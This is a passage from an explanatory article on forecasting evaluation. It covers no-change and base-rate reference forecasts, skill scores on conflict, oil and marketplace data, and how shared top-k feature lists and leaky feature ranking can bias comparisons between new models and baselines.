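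They then ran a rolling-origin evaluation with 47 monthly tests from 2020 to 2023, retraining the model for each one. XGBoost's average skill fell to −0.19 one day ahead, stayed near zero from two to four days ahead and reached only 0.07 to 0.14 at longer horizons. SARIMA, a classical statistical model that uses recent values and a weekly cycle, had positive average skill at every horizon, from 0.03 one day ahead to 0.20 six days ahead.

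García Crespi and colleagues didn't test SARIMA on the single split, so the reversal of rankings they describe is only between XGBoost and no-change. The two tests also cover different years, and the earliest monthly models were trained on only three years of patchy data. Averaging monthly skill scores can also exaggerate failures, because a skill score has no lower limit and no-change is very accurate in calm months. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, though, since XGBoost failed to beat no-change one day ahead in 34 of the 47 months.

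SARIMA's skill probably rises with the horizon largely because the no-change forecast gets worse. If concentrations six days apart have a correlation of about 0.2, always forecasting the average would also have a skill of 0.20 relative to no-change. García Crespi and colleagues acknowledge that seasonal or climatological baselines may be stronger at longer horizons.

### When the target is a monthly average

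Forecasters often work with monthly averages of daily prices, so "no change" can mean copying either last month's average or the last daily price. The choice matters because the monthly average is partly predictable even if the daily price is a random walk.

Let σ² be the variance of the price's change over a whole month. A step that comes a fraction t of the way through next month affects only the remaining 1 − t of the days, so it moves the month's average by 1 − t times its size. It therefore adds (1 − t)² times its variance to the expected squared error. The average of (1 − t)² over the month is 1/3, so using the last daily price to forecast next month's average has an expected squared error of σ²/3.

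Copying last month's average adds a second error, because that average differs from the price on the month's last day. The same calculation run backwards gives this error a variance of σ²/3 too. The two errors are independent because they come from separate steps, so their variances add up to 2σ²/3.

A model that receives the last daily price can therefore cut the squared error of the no-change forecast by roughly half (46% with 21 trading days in a month) without any predictive skill. A model that receives only monthly averages can also lower the squared error by about 6% by using the last change, because consecutive changes in the averages have a correlation of about 0.25. The advantage of the last daily price shrinks with the horizon, to 20% two months ahead and 3% twelve months ahead.

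Reinhard Ellwanger and Stephen Snudden raised this problem in research on forecasting the real price of oil. Similarly, *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* reports that using the end-of-month rate as the forecast worked better than using the month's average. If the monthly quantity in the invented example is an average of daily prices, this effect alone could account for the 12%.

### Series that are mostly zero

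Some series are zero most of the time, such as sales of a spare part or deaths from armed conflict in a peaceful country. Suppose a series is zero in 90% of months and 100 in the others, with no pattern in the timing.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 10 | 1,000 |
| Always the average (10) | 18 | 900 |
| No-change | 18 | 1,800 |

The median of this series is zero, so always forecasting zero gives the lowest mean absolute error of any constant forecast. Under squared error, the series average does slightly better than zero. The no-change forecast misses each isolated spike and then wrongly repeats it the following month, so it makes two errors where always forecasting zero makes one. It beats always forecasting zero in this example only if the spikes cluster, so that a month of 100 is more likely than not to be followed by another.

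Conflict deaths do cluster, which makes them a harder case. VIEWS, a research project that forecasts political violence, invited teams to predict monthly deaths for every country and for grid cells about 55 km wide in Africa and the Middle East. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that 87% of the country observations and 99% of the grid observations are zero. In an earlier VIEWS contest to predict the change in deaths, a no-change forecast beat most of the teams' models.

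The newer contest requires probability distributions, because a government may care more about a 1% chance of a catastrophe than about the most likely outcome, which is usually no deaths. The main measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome; lower scores are better. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

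A forecast that gives a distribution needs a simple reference that is also a distribution, such as one that treats each of the last 12 months' values as equally likely. If each month's value is an independent draw from the same distribution, the no-change forecast's expected score is the average gap between two draws. Forecasting the true distribution gives exactly half that expected score, and the 12-month reference gives about 54% of it. A forecast can therefore nearly halve the no-change score just by representing the uncertainty accurately.

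Hegre and colleagues tested four benchmarks on countries from 2018 to 2023, forecasting each year with data up to the previous October. They turned the last observed value into a distribution using a Poisson formula, which gives a narrow spread around that value.

| Benchmark | CRPS, 2018–2022 | CRPS, 2023 | All six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
| Last value | 54.0 | 679.0 | 158.2 |
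| Country's last 12 months | 49.2 | 50.4 | 49.4 |
| Random months from all countries over 20 years | 56.9 | 52.7 | 56.2 |

The last-value forecast beat "always zero" over the first five years and then did extremely badly in 2023. The likely cause is the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, which was very deadly in October 2022 and stopped with a truce in November. The last-value forecast copied October's deaths into every month of 2023. The 12-month distribution included October as only one of twelve values, so that month hurt its score only a little. On the grid, "always zero" and a distribution made from the past year in a cell and its neighbours both scored 0.45, while the last-value forecast scored 2.15.

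*Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-Based Conflicts Using Observed Markov Models* (Randahl and Vegelius, 2024) lists the country scores of 16 entries over the same six years. On CRPS, 13 beat the last value, 10 beat "always zero" and only 6 beat the 12-month distribution. The best entry, which looks for similar sequences of deaths in the past, scored 44.9, an improvement of 72% over the last value, 21% over "always zero" and 9% over the 12-month distribution. Only two entries beat all four benchmarks on all three of the contest's measures.

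One team had entered a version of the 12-month benchmark before the organisers added it, choosing the number of past months separately for each country and horizon. This version scored 54.5, worse than using 12 months everywhere. All these scores cover years that ended before the teams submitted their final models, so they are weaker evidence than the contest's main test, which ran from July 2024 to June 2025.

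### One total or 1,887 customers

A simple reference forecast can work well for a total but fail for its parts. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* measured this on an online marketplace where businesses hire technicians, using monthly spending from January 2021 to July 2026. The company's own forecast takes spending from the same month last year and adjusts it for recent growth.

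| | Market total | Individual customers |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 1 | 1,887 |
| Rank of the seasonal baseline | 2nd of 19 | 23rd of 25 |
| Methods significantly better | 0 | 19 |
| Rank with the same 19 methods and 8 cutoffs | 2nd | 17th |

The two rankings in the first comparison also differed in their methods, cutoffs and error measures. Five of the methods learn from many series at once, so they can't run on a single total. The last row of the table removes the differences in methods and cutoffs. Ranking the total by the customer error measure moved the baseline up to first, and weighting customers by their spending moved it only from 23rd to 20th. The lack of significant winners on the total is weaker evidence, because that test used 126 errors and the customer test used 66,068.

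This happens because customers' ups and downs largely cancel out in the total. In a typical month the total moved by 7% of its average level, while the median customer's spending moved by 32%. The total is smooth and seasonal, so it is easy to forecast from last year. A single customer's spending in one month last year is mostly noise, which the baseline copies into its forecast. The baseline fell to 14th of 19 even when the researchers divided the customers into only five groups by size, each with more than a thousand customers.

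They repeated the test on the public M5 data, which cover Walmart sales for 30,490 item-store combinations. A similar seasonal baseline came first of seven methods on total sales and last on individual items. After they added five foundation models, it came second of twelve on the total and last on the items. On Australian tourism data, whose regional series are already smooth, the baseline also fell from first to last of seven, but only one of the six other methods was significantly better than it, whereas all six were on M5.

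For individual customers, some simple forecasts were better references than the company's seasonal baseline. A weighted average of recent months, with a three-month span, ranked seventh of 25, and its error was 22% below that baseline. The winner, a neural network called DeepAR, had an error 26% below the baseline but only 5% below the weighted average. A paper that included only the seasonal baseline would have attributed the full 26% reduction to the network. On the M5 items, damped exponential smoothing beat every foundation model.

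Each customer probably doesn't need a separate reference, because choosing one good method mattered far more than tailoring the choice. The company's rule, which averages the three methods with the best past accuracy for each customer, closed 55% of the gap between always using the baseline and picking the best method with hindsight. Using DeepAR for everyone, with the baseline where DeepAR lacked enough history, closed 52%.

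A method that forecasts single numbers well may still be a poor reference for ranges. The researchers built prediction intervals from each method's past errors and ranked the methods again. On the marketplace data, the most accurate method for single numbers ranked eleventh for intervals. On M5 the two rankings mostly agreed, and the researchers haven't found out why the marketplace differs.

### What "no change" means for a yes/no question

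A yes/no question such as "Will the government fall this year?" has no last value to copy. "No change" could mean any of three things:

- The status quo: the government is in office now, so the forecast is "no", or 0%.
- The base rate: if similar governments fell in 8% of past years, the forecast is 8%.
- The current market price: if a prediction market puts the chance at 15% today, the forecast is 15%.

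Forecasters usually score such questions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). If events of this kind happen with probability b, always forecasting the status quo (0%) has an expected score of b, and forecasting the base rate has an expected score of b(1 − b). The base rate's skill over the status quo is therefore b, which is only 5% for events with a 5% chance. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, so beating it on rare events means very little. The logarithmic score separates the status quo from the base rate sharply, because it gives a 0% forecast an infinite penalty when the event happens.

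*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals, where forecasters estimate each cardinal's chance of becoming pope. The no-change forecast gives everyone 0%, and the base-rate forecast gives everyone 1%. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the others. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.0100 for the no-change forecast, 0.0099 for the base rate and 0.0085 for the informed forecaster. On calibration, which compares stated probabilities with how often the events happen, the base-rate forecast looks perfect and the informed one looks worse, even though it is more useful.

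Mixing rare and common events creates another problem, because the average score can rank forecasters differently from a comparison with each group's own base rate. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. One forecaster gets every 5% question exactly right and uses the base rate for the rest, which gives an average Brier score of about 0.125. A second uses the base rate on the 5% questions and improves the score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15. The second forecaster's average is about 0.10, which looks better. Comparing each group with its own base rate reverses the order. The first forecaster has a skill of 100% on the 5% questions, the second has 40% on the 50% questions, and each has zero on the other group.

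The base rate has to come from earlier cases, since calculating it from the test questions would leak their answers into the forecast. Forecasters must also decide which cases count as similar, and sensible people may choose differently.

No single definition of the no-change forecast fits every question in ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters. By the counts that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, about 2,000 of its 6,402 questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms. The rest come from data series such as conflict records and share prices, and many of them ask whether a number will go up. For those questions, the last value is exactly the threshold between yes and no. Taken literally, "no change" means the number won't rise, so the answer is "no". But if the number is a share price that follows a random walk, the no-change forecast corresponds to a probability of about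 50% that it will rise.

On questions with an active market, the current price is usually the hardest reference to beat, for the same reason that share prices are hard to forecast. But a language model that finds the price through a search can match the crowd without any forecasting ability of its own. Paleka and colleagues propose measuring how much better a forecaster is than the crowd, so that copying the price gets no credit. Researchers could then give the model the price. They have to use the price at the moment of the forecast, because a price from three days later includes three more days of news.

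### Periodic benchmarks and the case for one shared reference

The choice of reference matters most when a whole field tests on the same few datasets. Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeking SOTA* that this practice has produced illusory gains. Since about 2021, many papers on long-horizon forecasting have used the same nine datasets, on subjects such as electricity, traffic and weather. Most of these datasets have strong daily, weekly or yearly cycles that continue from the training data into the test data. A model that learns the cycle does well, but so does a method that needs much less computation.

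Saqur and colleagues' low-compute method is autoregression, which forecasts each value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. They compared it with published results for about two dozen models on four of the datasets, all from electricity transformers, at four horizons each. Autoregression had a lower squared error than CALF, a 2025 model that adapts a language model, in all 16 combinations, and than TimeMixer++, also from 2025, in 14. One version of TTM, a small pretrained model, beat autoregression in 11. Saqur and colleagues took most of the rival results from other papers without rerunning the models, so differences in set-up may explain some of the narrow margins.

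They want every deep learning paper to include simple baselines that suit its data. On these nine datasets that means a method that can follow a cycle, except for exchange rates, where the right baseline is the no-change forecast. They also want new benchmarks with sudden shifts and changing volatility, since success on regular cycles is weak evidence of how a model handles either.

The argument for a single shared reference is that tailored ones make papers hard to compare. If one paper divides its errors by those of the no-change forecast and another by those of a 12-month average, readers can't compare the two scores directly. If both use the same test data and the same reference, a model that scores 0.70 has 12.5% less error than one that scores 0.80. A stronger reference would raise both scores without changing that percentage, so a weak reference does no harm when the goal is to rank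 models.

When researchers average scores across several datasets, the choice of reference can change which model ranks first, unless they use a suitable average. Suppose model A has errors of 2 and 6 on two datasets, model B has errors of 4 and 4, and each error is divided by the reference's error on the same dataset. If the reference has errors of 4 and 8, the mean ratios are 0.625 for A and 0.75 for B, so A ranks first. If the reference has errors of 8 and 4, the means are 0.875 and 0.75, so B ranks first. With the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two ratios' product, A ranks first with either reference. Haugland and colleagues use the geometric mean for such ratios, with the seasonal naive forecast as the common reference.

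A shared reference also requires dividing every method's errors by the same quantity. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* reports getting this wrong at first. It divided the errors of the company's selection rule by the seasonal naive forecast's mean absolute error, but divided every other method's errors by that forecast's root mean squared error, which is larger. This made the rule look much worse than the baseline. With the correct divisor, its error was 23.5% lower.

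A shared reference can mislead people who read a score as a measure of skill. On hourly electricity data, a score of 0.70 against no-change looks like a 30% improvement, but copying yesterday's values could score below 0.50. Researchers can keep no-change as the common divisor and show this by giving the best simple forecast its own row in the table.

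## How can giving every baseline the same top 50 features bias a comparison?

Most baselines other than the no-change forecast need features. Researchers often set a feature budget, which is a fixed limit on how many features a model may use, and fill it by ranking the candidates and keeping the top k, such as the 50 highest-ranked of 500. Giving every baseline the same 50 can be unfair, because a baseline may perform much worse, or much better, with those 50 than it would with all 500.

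### Why researchers limit the number of features

Models take longer to fit when they have more features, and finding a good combination of features takes longer still, since there are about 10^69 ways to choose 50 features from 500. The search in *Wrappers for feature subset selection* (Kohavi and John, 1997) tried only a tiny share of the combinations on a dataset with 180 features and still took 15 hours on a workstation of the time. Some models also limit how many features they can use. A pretrained model may have a fixed number of input slots, and a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once.

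Extra features can also make predictions worse. A model trained on only a few hundred observations will find chance patterns in irrelevant features, a problem called overfitting. Kohavi and John ran C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, on an artificial problem with three relevant features and three irrelevant ones. Its error rate was 24.3% with all six features and 11.1% with only the relevant three.

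Giving every model the same features also makes a better control, because a difference in errors then can't come from the features. *A Reproducible Benchmark-Validity Audit and Calibration Study for Cross-Home Fault Diagnosis* (Saydirasulov, Buriboev and colleagues, 2026) used a shared feature set in this way to examine public data from ten smart homes, where simple rules, not experts, had labelled the faults. Some of the features restated those rules. Removing these features lowered scores towards the level that models reach on randomly shuffled labels. On household power data, the same step cut the score from 0.963 to 0.445, where 1 is perfect. Every type of model had the same features, and the high scores came from those inputs rather than from the choice of model.

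This last reason applies only if the proposed model has the same features too, which isn't so in the invented example.

### The best features depend on the model

Kohavi and John define the best set of features as the one that gives a particular learning method its highest accuracy on a particular kind of data, so the best set can differ between methods and kinds of data. More features would never worsen the forecasts of someone who knew the exact probability of every outcome. Real methods have limited data and can represent only some patterns, so they sometimes forecast better without a relevant feature.

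Suppose the answer is "yes" if C is true, or if A and B are both true. All three features matter, but a method that can only join conditions with "and" does best with C alone, which gives the right answer in seven of the eight possible cases. Adding either A or B as a second condition makes it less accurate.

Kohavi and John show that the same feature can hurt one method and help another. In an artificial problem called Corral, four features determine the answer exactly, a fifth is random, and a sixth matches the answer 75% of the time. C4.5, a decision-tree method, splits the data on the sixth feature first because it looks best on its own. Each branch then has too few cases for C4.5 to find the true rule. Without the sixth feature, C4.5 finds the correct tree. Naive Bayes, which treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence, can't represent the true rule, so the sixth feature helps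 it. Its accuracy rises from 87.5% with the four real features to 90.6% when the sixth is added.

A short list can also hide a difference between methods. On another artificial problem, Monk3, Naive Bayes was right 97.2% of the time with all six features, while ID3, a decision-tree method, was right 90.3%. After a search picked two features for each method, both scored 97.2%. Naive Bayes would look clearly better in a paper that reported only the first comparison and equal to ID3 in one that reported only the second, though both results would be correct for the features used.

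The problem isn't always serious. On the DNA-sequence dataset, which has 180 features, the search picked 11 features for each method, and the two methods had nine in common. Both methods became more accurate, so a shared list probably wouldn't have lowered the accuracy of either one much.

Kohavi and John recommend a wrapper, which tries out sets of features on the learning method and keeps the set that does best. This gives each method in the comparison features that suit it. A wrapper takes far more computing than a single ranking and can overfit, because a search through hundreds of sets will find some that do well by luck. Kohavi and John warn that the accuracy measured during the search is too optimistic, and they score the final choice on separate data.

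### How a shared list can favour the new model

In the invented example, the limit of 50 applies to the ridge regression and the random forest but not to the proposed model. Any useful information in the other 450 features gives that model an advantage, even if the 50 are chosen carefully. The exemption can be harder to spot when a paper gives the baselines 50 summary statistics, such as last month's average, and gives the proposed model the full history used to calculate them.

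The ranking method also matters. Ranking features by their individual correlation with the target suits a linear regression but misses features that matter only in combination. Suppose a machine runs when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is on half the time, independently of the other. Neither switch alone is correlated with whether the machine runs, so both could rank last out of 500 features, even though a model that can combine them would predict perfectly from just those two.

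Rankings from decision trees can also leave out features that would help another type of model. Kohavi and John discuss an earlier method that gave a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the most similar past cases, only the features a decision tree had used. This worked on some datasets. But a tree divides its data at every split and runs out of cases after a few splits, so it may leave out relevant features that a nearest-neighbour model could use. Ranking features by their importance to the proposed model can put the baselines at a similar disadvantage, because the list was made for a different model.

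Near-duplicate features can fill the top 50. Suppose 50 of the 500 features are slightly different versions of one temperature reading that each have a correlation of 0.6 with the target. Another feature has a correlation of 0.5 with the target and is uncorrelated with temperature. A ranking by correlation fills all 50 places with temperature, which explains about 36% of the target's variance. One temperature reading and the other feature would together explain 61%. Kohavi and John note that the ranking method Relief has this weakness because it scores features by relevance and doesn't remove redundant ones.

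A single top-50 list also ignores differences between targets. If a feature has an importance of 0.4 in ten of the invented example's 200 regions and zero in the other 190, its average importance is 0.02, and it ranks below a feature with an importance of 0.03 everywhere. If it misses the top 50, the baselines lose the best feature for those ten regions, while a model with all 500 features can still use it. Rankings can also change over time, so natural gas prices might rank low as a predictor of European inflation in data up to 2019 and near the top in data up to 2022.

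The most damaging omission is often the target's own recent values. They may not be among the candidates, especially if the researchers think of features as outside information such as prices and weather. On a stationary series with a month-to-month autocorrelation of 0.9, a ridge regression without last month's value has to explain 80% of the variance from other features just to match the no-change forecast. With that value alone, it could explain 81%. Omitting recent values may be why a standard model loses to no-change in some papers, and anyone who sees that result should check the baseline's inputs before concluding that the series is hard to forecast.

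Researchers can also choose k after seeing the results. Suppose a new model is no better than the baseline, and its measured margin has a standard error of 2 percentage points. Researchers who try five values of k and report the largest margin will report an average win of about 2.3 points if the five margins are independent. The margins usually come from the same test data, so they will be correlated and the average false win will be smaller, but still above zero. Choosing k separately for each model on validation data is ordinary tuning and avoids this problem.

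### A worked example with ridge regression

The shared 50-feature limit can also help a baseline. Whether it helps or hurts depends largely on whether the signal is dense, with many features each carrying a little of the predictive information, or sparse, with a few features carrying nearly all of it.

Suppose there are 500 independent features and 600 observations. The target has a variance of 1. The features together could explain 0.5 of it, and the rest is noise. The baseline is a ridge regression with the best possible penalty. Its R² is the share of the target's variance that it explains in new data, which can't exceed 0.5 for any model here.

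Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, derive the error of the best-tuned ridge regression when the numbers of features and observations are both large. Let a be the variance that the model's features could explain divided by the variance they can't, and let c be the number of observations per feature, minus one. For independent features, the formula is

expected squared error ÷ unexplainable variance = ½[1 − ca + √((1 + ca)² + 4a)]

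With all 500 features, c is 600/500 − 1 = 0.2 and a is 0.5/0.5 = 1. The right-hand side is ½[0.8 + √5.44] = 1.566. Multiplying by the unexplainable variance of 0.5 gives an expected squared error of 0.783, so R² is 0.217.

With only 50 features, c rises to 600/50 − 1 = 11. If the signal is spread equally across all 500 features, any 50 of them carry a tenth of it, or 0.05. The signal in the other 450 acts as extra noise, so the unexplainable variance rises from 0.5 to 0.95. If 20 features carry the whole signal and the list includes them all, the 50-feature limit removes only useless features and the unexplainable variance stays at 0.5.

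| | All 500 features | 50 features, signal spread equally | 50 features, including all 20 that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable variance | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Unexplainable variance | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| a | 1 | 0.053 | 1 |
| c | 0.2 | 11 | 11 |
| Right-hand side of the formula | 1.566 | 1.033 | 1.083 |
| Expected squared error | 0.783 | 0.981 | 0.541 |
| R² | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

The first column applies to both kinds of signal. *Ridge regression and asymptotic minimax estimation over spheres of growing dimension* (Dicker, 2016) shows that with independent, normally distributed features, the error of the best-tuned ridge regression depends on the total strength of the signal, not on how it is spread across the features. Ridge regression shrinks all the coefficients but drops none, so it can't take advantage of a sparse signal unless someone removes the useless features first.

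Now suppose the "new" model is the same ridge regression with all 500 features. If the signal is spread equally across them, its squared error is 20% lower than that of the baseline with 50. Its root mean squared error is 11% lower, close to the 12% in the invented example, although both use the same method. If the signal is sparse and the list of 50 is good, the "new" model's squared error is 45% higher than the baseline's.

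Most real signals lie between these extremes. According to the formula, the list has to contain about 54% of the signal for a ridge regression with 50 features to match one with 500. More data raises this threshold, because the model can then estimate all 500 coefficients well and gains less from dropping features. With 6,000 observations, the threshold is about 93%.

| R² | 600 observations | 6,000 observations |
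|---|---|---|
| All 500 features | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 50 features, signal spread equally | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 50 features, including all 20 that matter | 0.46 | 0.50 |

With the larger sample, the 50-feature limit can raise R² by at most 0.04 but can lower it by more than 0.4. The limit is therefore much easier to defend on a small dataset than on a large one.

The formula is for large samples, but Dobriban and Wager found that their results were accurate in simulations with as few as 20 observations. The assumption that features are independent matters more. In real data, 50 features can often replace many of those left out, so the loss from a budget is usually smaller than in the middle column of the first table.

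The calculation also assumes that the list was chosen without using the 600 observations. If researchers rank the features by correlation on them, they will usually find at least 19 of the 20 that matter. The rest of the 50 will be features that happen to correlate with the target in the training data, so the R² will be somewhat below 0.46. When the signal is spread equally, no ranking can raise the R² above 0.05, because 50 of the features can explain only 5% of the variance.

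Other models would gain or lose different amounts. The lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, selects features itself, so a good list helps it less. If a paper gives the lasso and ridge regression the same 50 features and the signal is sparse, the list provides ridge regression with most of the feature selection that the lasso was designed to do.

### When the ranking uses the test data

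Ranking the features on the whole dataset, including the test data, is a form of leakage that flatters every model that uses the list.

Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman warn against it in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, and Hastie (2005) demonstrates the problem in lecture slides. The example has 20,000 genes and patients who are each randomly assigned one of two labels. The genes contain no information about the labels, so any method will be wrong half the time on new patients. The classifier uses the 200 genes that correlate best with the labels across all the patients, and gives each patient the label of the group whose average on those genes is closer.

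The usual test is cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out some patients, fits the method to the rest and scores it on the ones held out. In this demonstration, the estimated error can be zero because the researcher already used the held-out patients to pick the genes, so the chosen genes match those patients' labels too. If the researcher picks the genes again in each round, without the held-out patients, the estimated error goes back to about 50%.

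Chance correlations are large when there are many features and few observations. Lecture slides from the University of Michigan use 5,000 features and 50 samples. If all the features were noise, the top 50 would each have a correlation of at least about 0.36 with the labels, positive or negative. Stanford's *K-fold cross-validation* uses 1,000 genes and 200 people and keeps the top 20 genes, so the minimum would be about 0.16.

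The problem remains with datasets of a size more typical of forecasting. Suppose a researcher has 500 features that are all noise and ranks them using all 800 observations. The researcher then fits a linear regression with the top 50 features to the first 600 observations and tests it on the last 200. The regression will appear to explain roughly a tenth of the variance in the test data. If the researcher had ranked the features using only the first 600 observations, the regression would have done worse than forecasting the average.

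A leaky ranking helps only the models that use the list. In the invented example, those are the ridge regression and the random forest, so a leak would make the baselines look too good, and the new model's true advantage would be larger than 12%. If the new model used the list and was compared only with the no-change forecast, the leak would make its advantage look too large. A paper can have both a feature limit that handicaps the baselines and a leak that helps them, in which case the net effect can't be worked out from the published errors.

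Researchers can avoid the leak by ranking the features again at every cutoff, using only earlier data. The textbook makes an exception for screening that ignores the target, such as keeping the 1,000 features with the highest variance. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) disputes the common belief that this is always safe. Forecasting adds another risk, because a feature's variance over the whole series can reveal that it will become volatile during the test period.

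Researchers may be tempted to make this kind of mistake when the honest result is disappointing. The textbook section *A Case Study* uses a real project to show the dangers of combining feature selection and cross-validation incorrectly. The project had 150 samples and about 10,000 features, and the researcher wanted an accuracy of at least 80%. After a broad search through the settings of two methods, the best cross-validation accuracy was just under 60%.

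### A real case: predicting depression and anxiety in children

De Lacy, Ramshaw and Lam (2025), in *Predicting the onset of internalizing disorders in early adolescence using deep learning*, gave all their baselines the same preselected features. They used 5,810 features from a large US study of children aged 9 and 10, including brain scans, sleep and family life, to predict depression, anxiety and somatic symptom disorder. Somatic symptom disorder involves physical symptoms such as headaches and stomach aches. For each disorder they predicted cases at ages 9–10, all cases at 11–12, and new cases at 11–12, which makes nine tasks.

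The researchers split the children into training and test sets before selecting any features. Their first filter kept every feature with a non-zero relationship to the target. Even useless features nearly always have some relationship to the target by chance, so the filter removed fewer than 50 of the 5,810. They then kept the features chosen by either the lasso or Boruta, a selection method based on random forests. This left between 58 features (for all cases of depression at 11–12) and 207 (for all cases of somatic symptom disorder at the same age). They made a separate list for each task, which avoids the problem of one global list.

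The proposed model was a neural network. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best settings found so far, chose its hyperparameters and a subset of the listed features. The baselines were a logistic regression, a random forest and a support vector machine, all standard methods for sorting cases into groups. They used every feature on the list and the default settings of scikit-learn, a popular software package.

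| | Neural network | Three baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 4 to 10 in the final models | 58 to 207 |
| Tuning | About 40,000 model fits per task | None |
| Average accuracy over nine tasks | 86.1% | 87.5% to 88.7% |

De Lacy and colleagues describe the accuracies as highly comparable and present the smaller number of features as their model's main benefit. The results are good evidence that the elaborate search did not predict more accurately than ordinary methods, because the untuned baselines were still slightly ahead even though the neural network had two advantages. First, the researchers combined the lasso with Boruta because this raised their own model's accuracy by 1–10% compared with the lasso alone. Second, they ran the 100 best models from training on the test set and reported the best results, so the 86.1% is probably too high.

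The list may also have suited the baselines. The lasso is a linear method, like logistic regression, and Boruta uses random forests, so two of the three baselines received features picked by methods of their own kind. The main comparison doesn't show how large this effect was, because the baselines ran only on the selected features. They might have done much worse with all 5,810 features and a few thousand children at most, though tuning might have helped.

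The finding of no significant difference is weaker than it looks. The p-values, between 0.23 and 0.54, are about what a test would give if it treated the two sets of nine accuracies as unrelated. The neural network's accuracy ranged from 78.9% to 94.2% across the tasks, so such a test could easily miss a gap of one or two points between methods. Comparing the methods task by task would be more sensitive and might show that the baselines were reliably better.

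The study also can't show that the evolutionary search is the reason so few features were enough, because none of the baselines was limited to so few. The right comparison for that claim would have been a logistic regression limited to ten features, chosen by a stronger lasso penalty on the training data.

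## How much does the feature budget change results in practice?

To measure the effect of a feature budget, researchers have to change the features while keeping the data, models and test period fixed. In experiments that do this, the effect ranges from almost nothing to more than ten times the difference between good models.

### Solar power, ozone and lake water

In *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting*, Khan, Bakht and colleagues (2026) forecast the hourly output of a small solar plant in Porto, Portugal, one day ahead. They trained models on about two years of data and tested them on the following year. The smaller feature set had six weather forecasts for the plant's location: sunlight, temperature and four measures of cloud. The larger set had 21 features, including the sun's position, the sunlight expected under a clear sky, forecasts for the surrounding area and the plant's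 recent output. The table gives root mean squared errors as a percentage of the plant's capacity. Extra Trees is a variant of the random forest whose trees split the data more randomly.

| Model | 6 features | 21 features |
|---|---|---|
| Extra Trees | 14.42 | 11.62 |
| XGBoost | 14.46 | 11.66 |
| Random forest | 14.63 | 11.71 |
| Single decision tree | 14.93 | 12.99 |
| Linear regression | – | 12.32 |

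Using all 21 features instead of six lowered the errors of Extra Trees, XGBoost and the random forest by 2.8 to 2.9 points. With 21 features, the seven best models were within 0.21 points of each other, so the choice of features mattered over ten times as much as the choice among good algorithms. Extra Trees has a 6% lower error than linear regression when both use 21 features, but a comparison that gave Extra Trees only six would show a 15% lower error for the linear regression.

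The content of the features mattered more than their number. When Khan and colleagues removed four features that largely repeated others, the error of LightGBM, another tree-based method, rose only from 11.79% to 11.85%. A linear regression that used only forecast sunlight had an error of 14.10%, lower than that of any tree model with six features.

In *A data-driven approach to the forecasting of ground-level ozone concentration*, Marvin, Nespoli and colleagues (2020) forecast the daily peak in ozone at seven sites in southern Switzerland. They had between 1,700 and 2,100 features per site, but only 587 summer days for training and 151 for testing. On data from the training years, they tried values of k from 6 to 36. The errors stopped falling at about 24 features, and they chose 30.

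They then compared the full feature set with three subsets of 30 features. The first had the features with the highest Shapley values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions. A genetic algorithm chose the second, and the third was random. The table shows root mean squared errors in micrograms per cubic metre for XGBoost and two similar tree-based methods, averaged over the sites with the best, middling and worst results.

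| Method | 30 by Shapley value | 30 by genetic algorithm | All features | 30 at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSBoost | 19.5 | 20.7 | 20.2 | 23.2 |
| XGBoost | 20.6 | 21.0 | 21.1 | 24.8 |
| NGBoost | 19.9 | 21.0 | 21.3 | 23.2 |

Choosing 30 features by Shapley value lowered the error by 3% to 7% compared with using all features, while choosing 30 at random raised it by 9% to 17%. NGBoost gained the most from the Shapley list, possibly because the Shapley values came from an NGBoost model, but three sites are too few to be sure.

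The lasso, by contrast, ranked best with all the features, probably because it selects features itself. Marvin and colleagues used the 30 Shapley features for every method in their main comparison, which helps the tree methods and somewhat handicaps the lasso.

The shared list may have hurt ridge regression much more. For evening forecasts at one site, Mendrisio, ridge regression had a root mean squared error of 109.9, compared with 22.9 for the lasso with the same 30 features. Their mean absolute errors were much closer, at 26.4 and 17.6. A single day on which ridge regression missed by about 1,300 micrograms would produce both gaps. Capping its forecasts at the highest ozone level in the training data would have removed most of that error.

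Chatterjee and Chowdhury (2026), in *Data-driven Lake Water Quality Forecasting for Time Series with Missing Data*, predicted the clarity of 30 lakes in Maine, measured by how deep a disk can sink before it disappears from view. They ranked 13 features, added them to a ridge regression one at a time, and looked for the smallest number that kept the error within 5% of the error with all 13. Four features were enough on average. When they also shortened the training history, a typical lake needed only one feature and 64 recent measurements, but 10 of the 30 lakes had no smaller combination that met the target.

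This is weak evidence for a small budget, because the 13-feature model was poor. Its average R² on the test data was −0.21, so its squared error was larger than if it had always forecast the test period's average (which nobody would have known in advance). A model can come within 5% of a poor forecast without useful features. ARIMA, a classical method that normally uses only a series' own past, had an error 2.4% above the ridge regression's on the measure used for the 5% rule, although its plain mean absolute error was 42% higher. Chatterjee and Chowdhury also chose the smaller sets by their errors on the test data, and they list a separate validation set as future work.

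### Economic forecasts: when selection helps and when it doesn't

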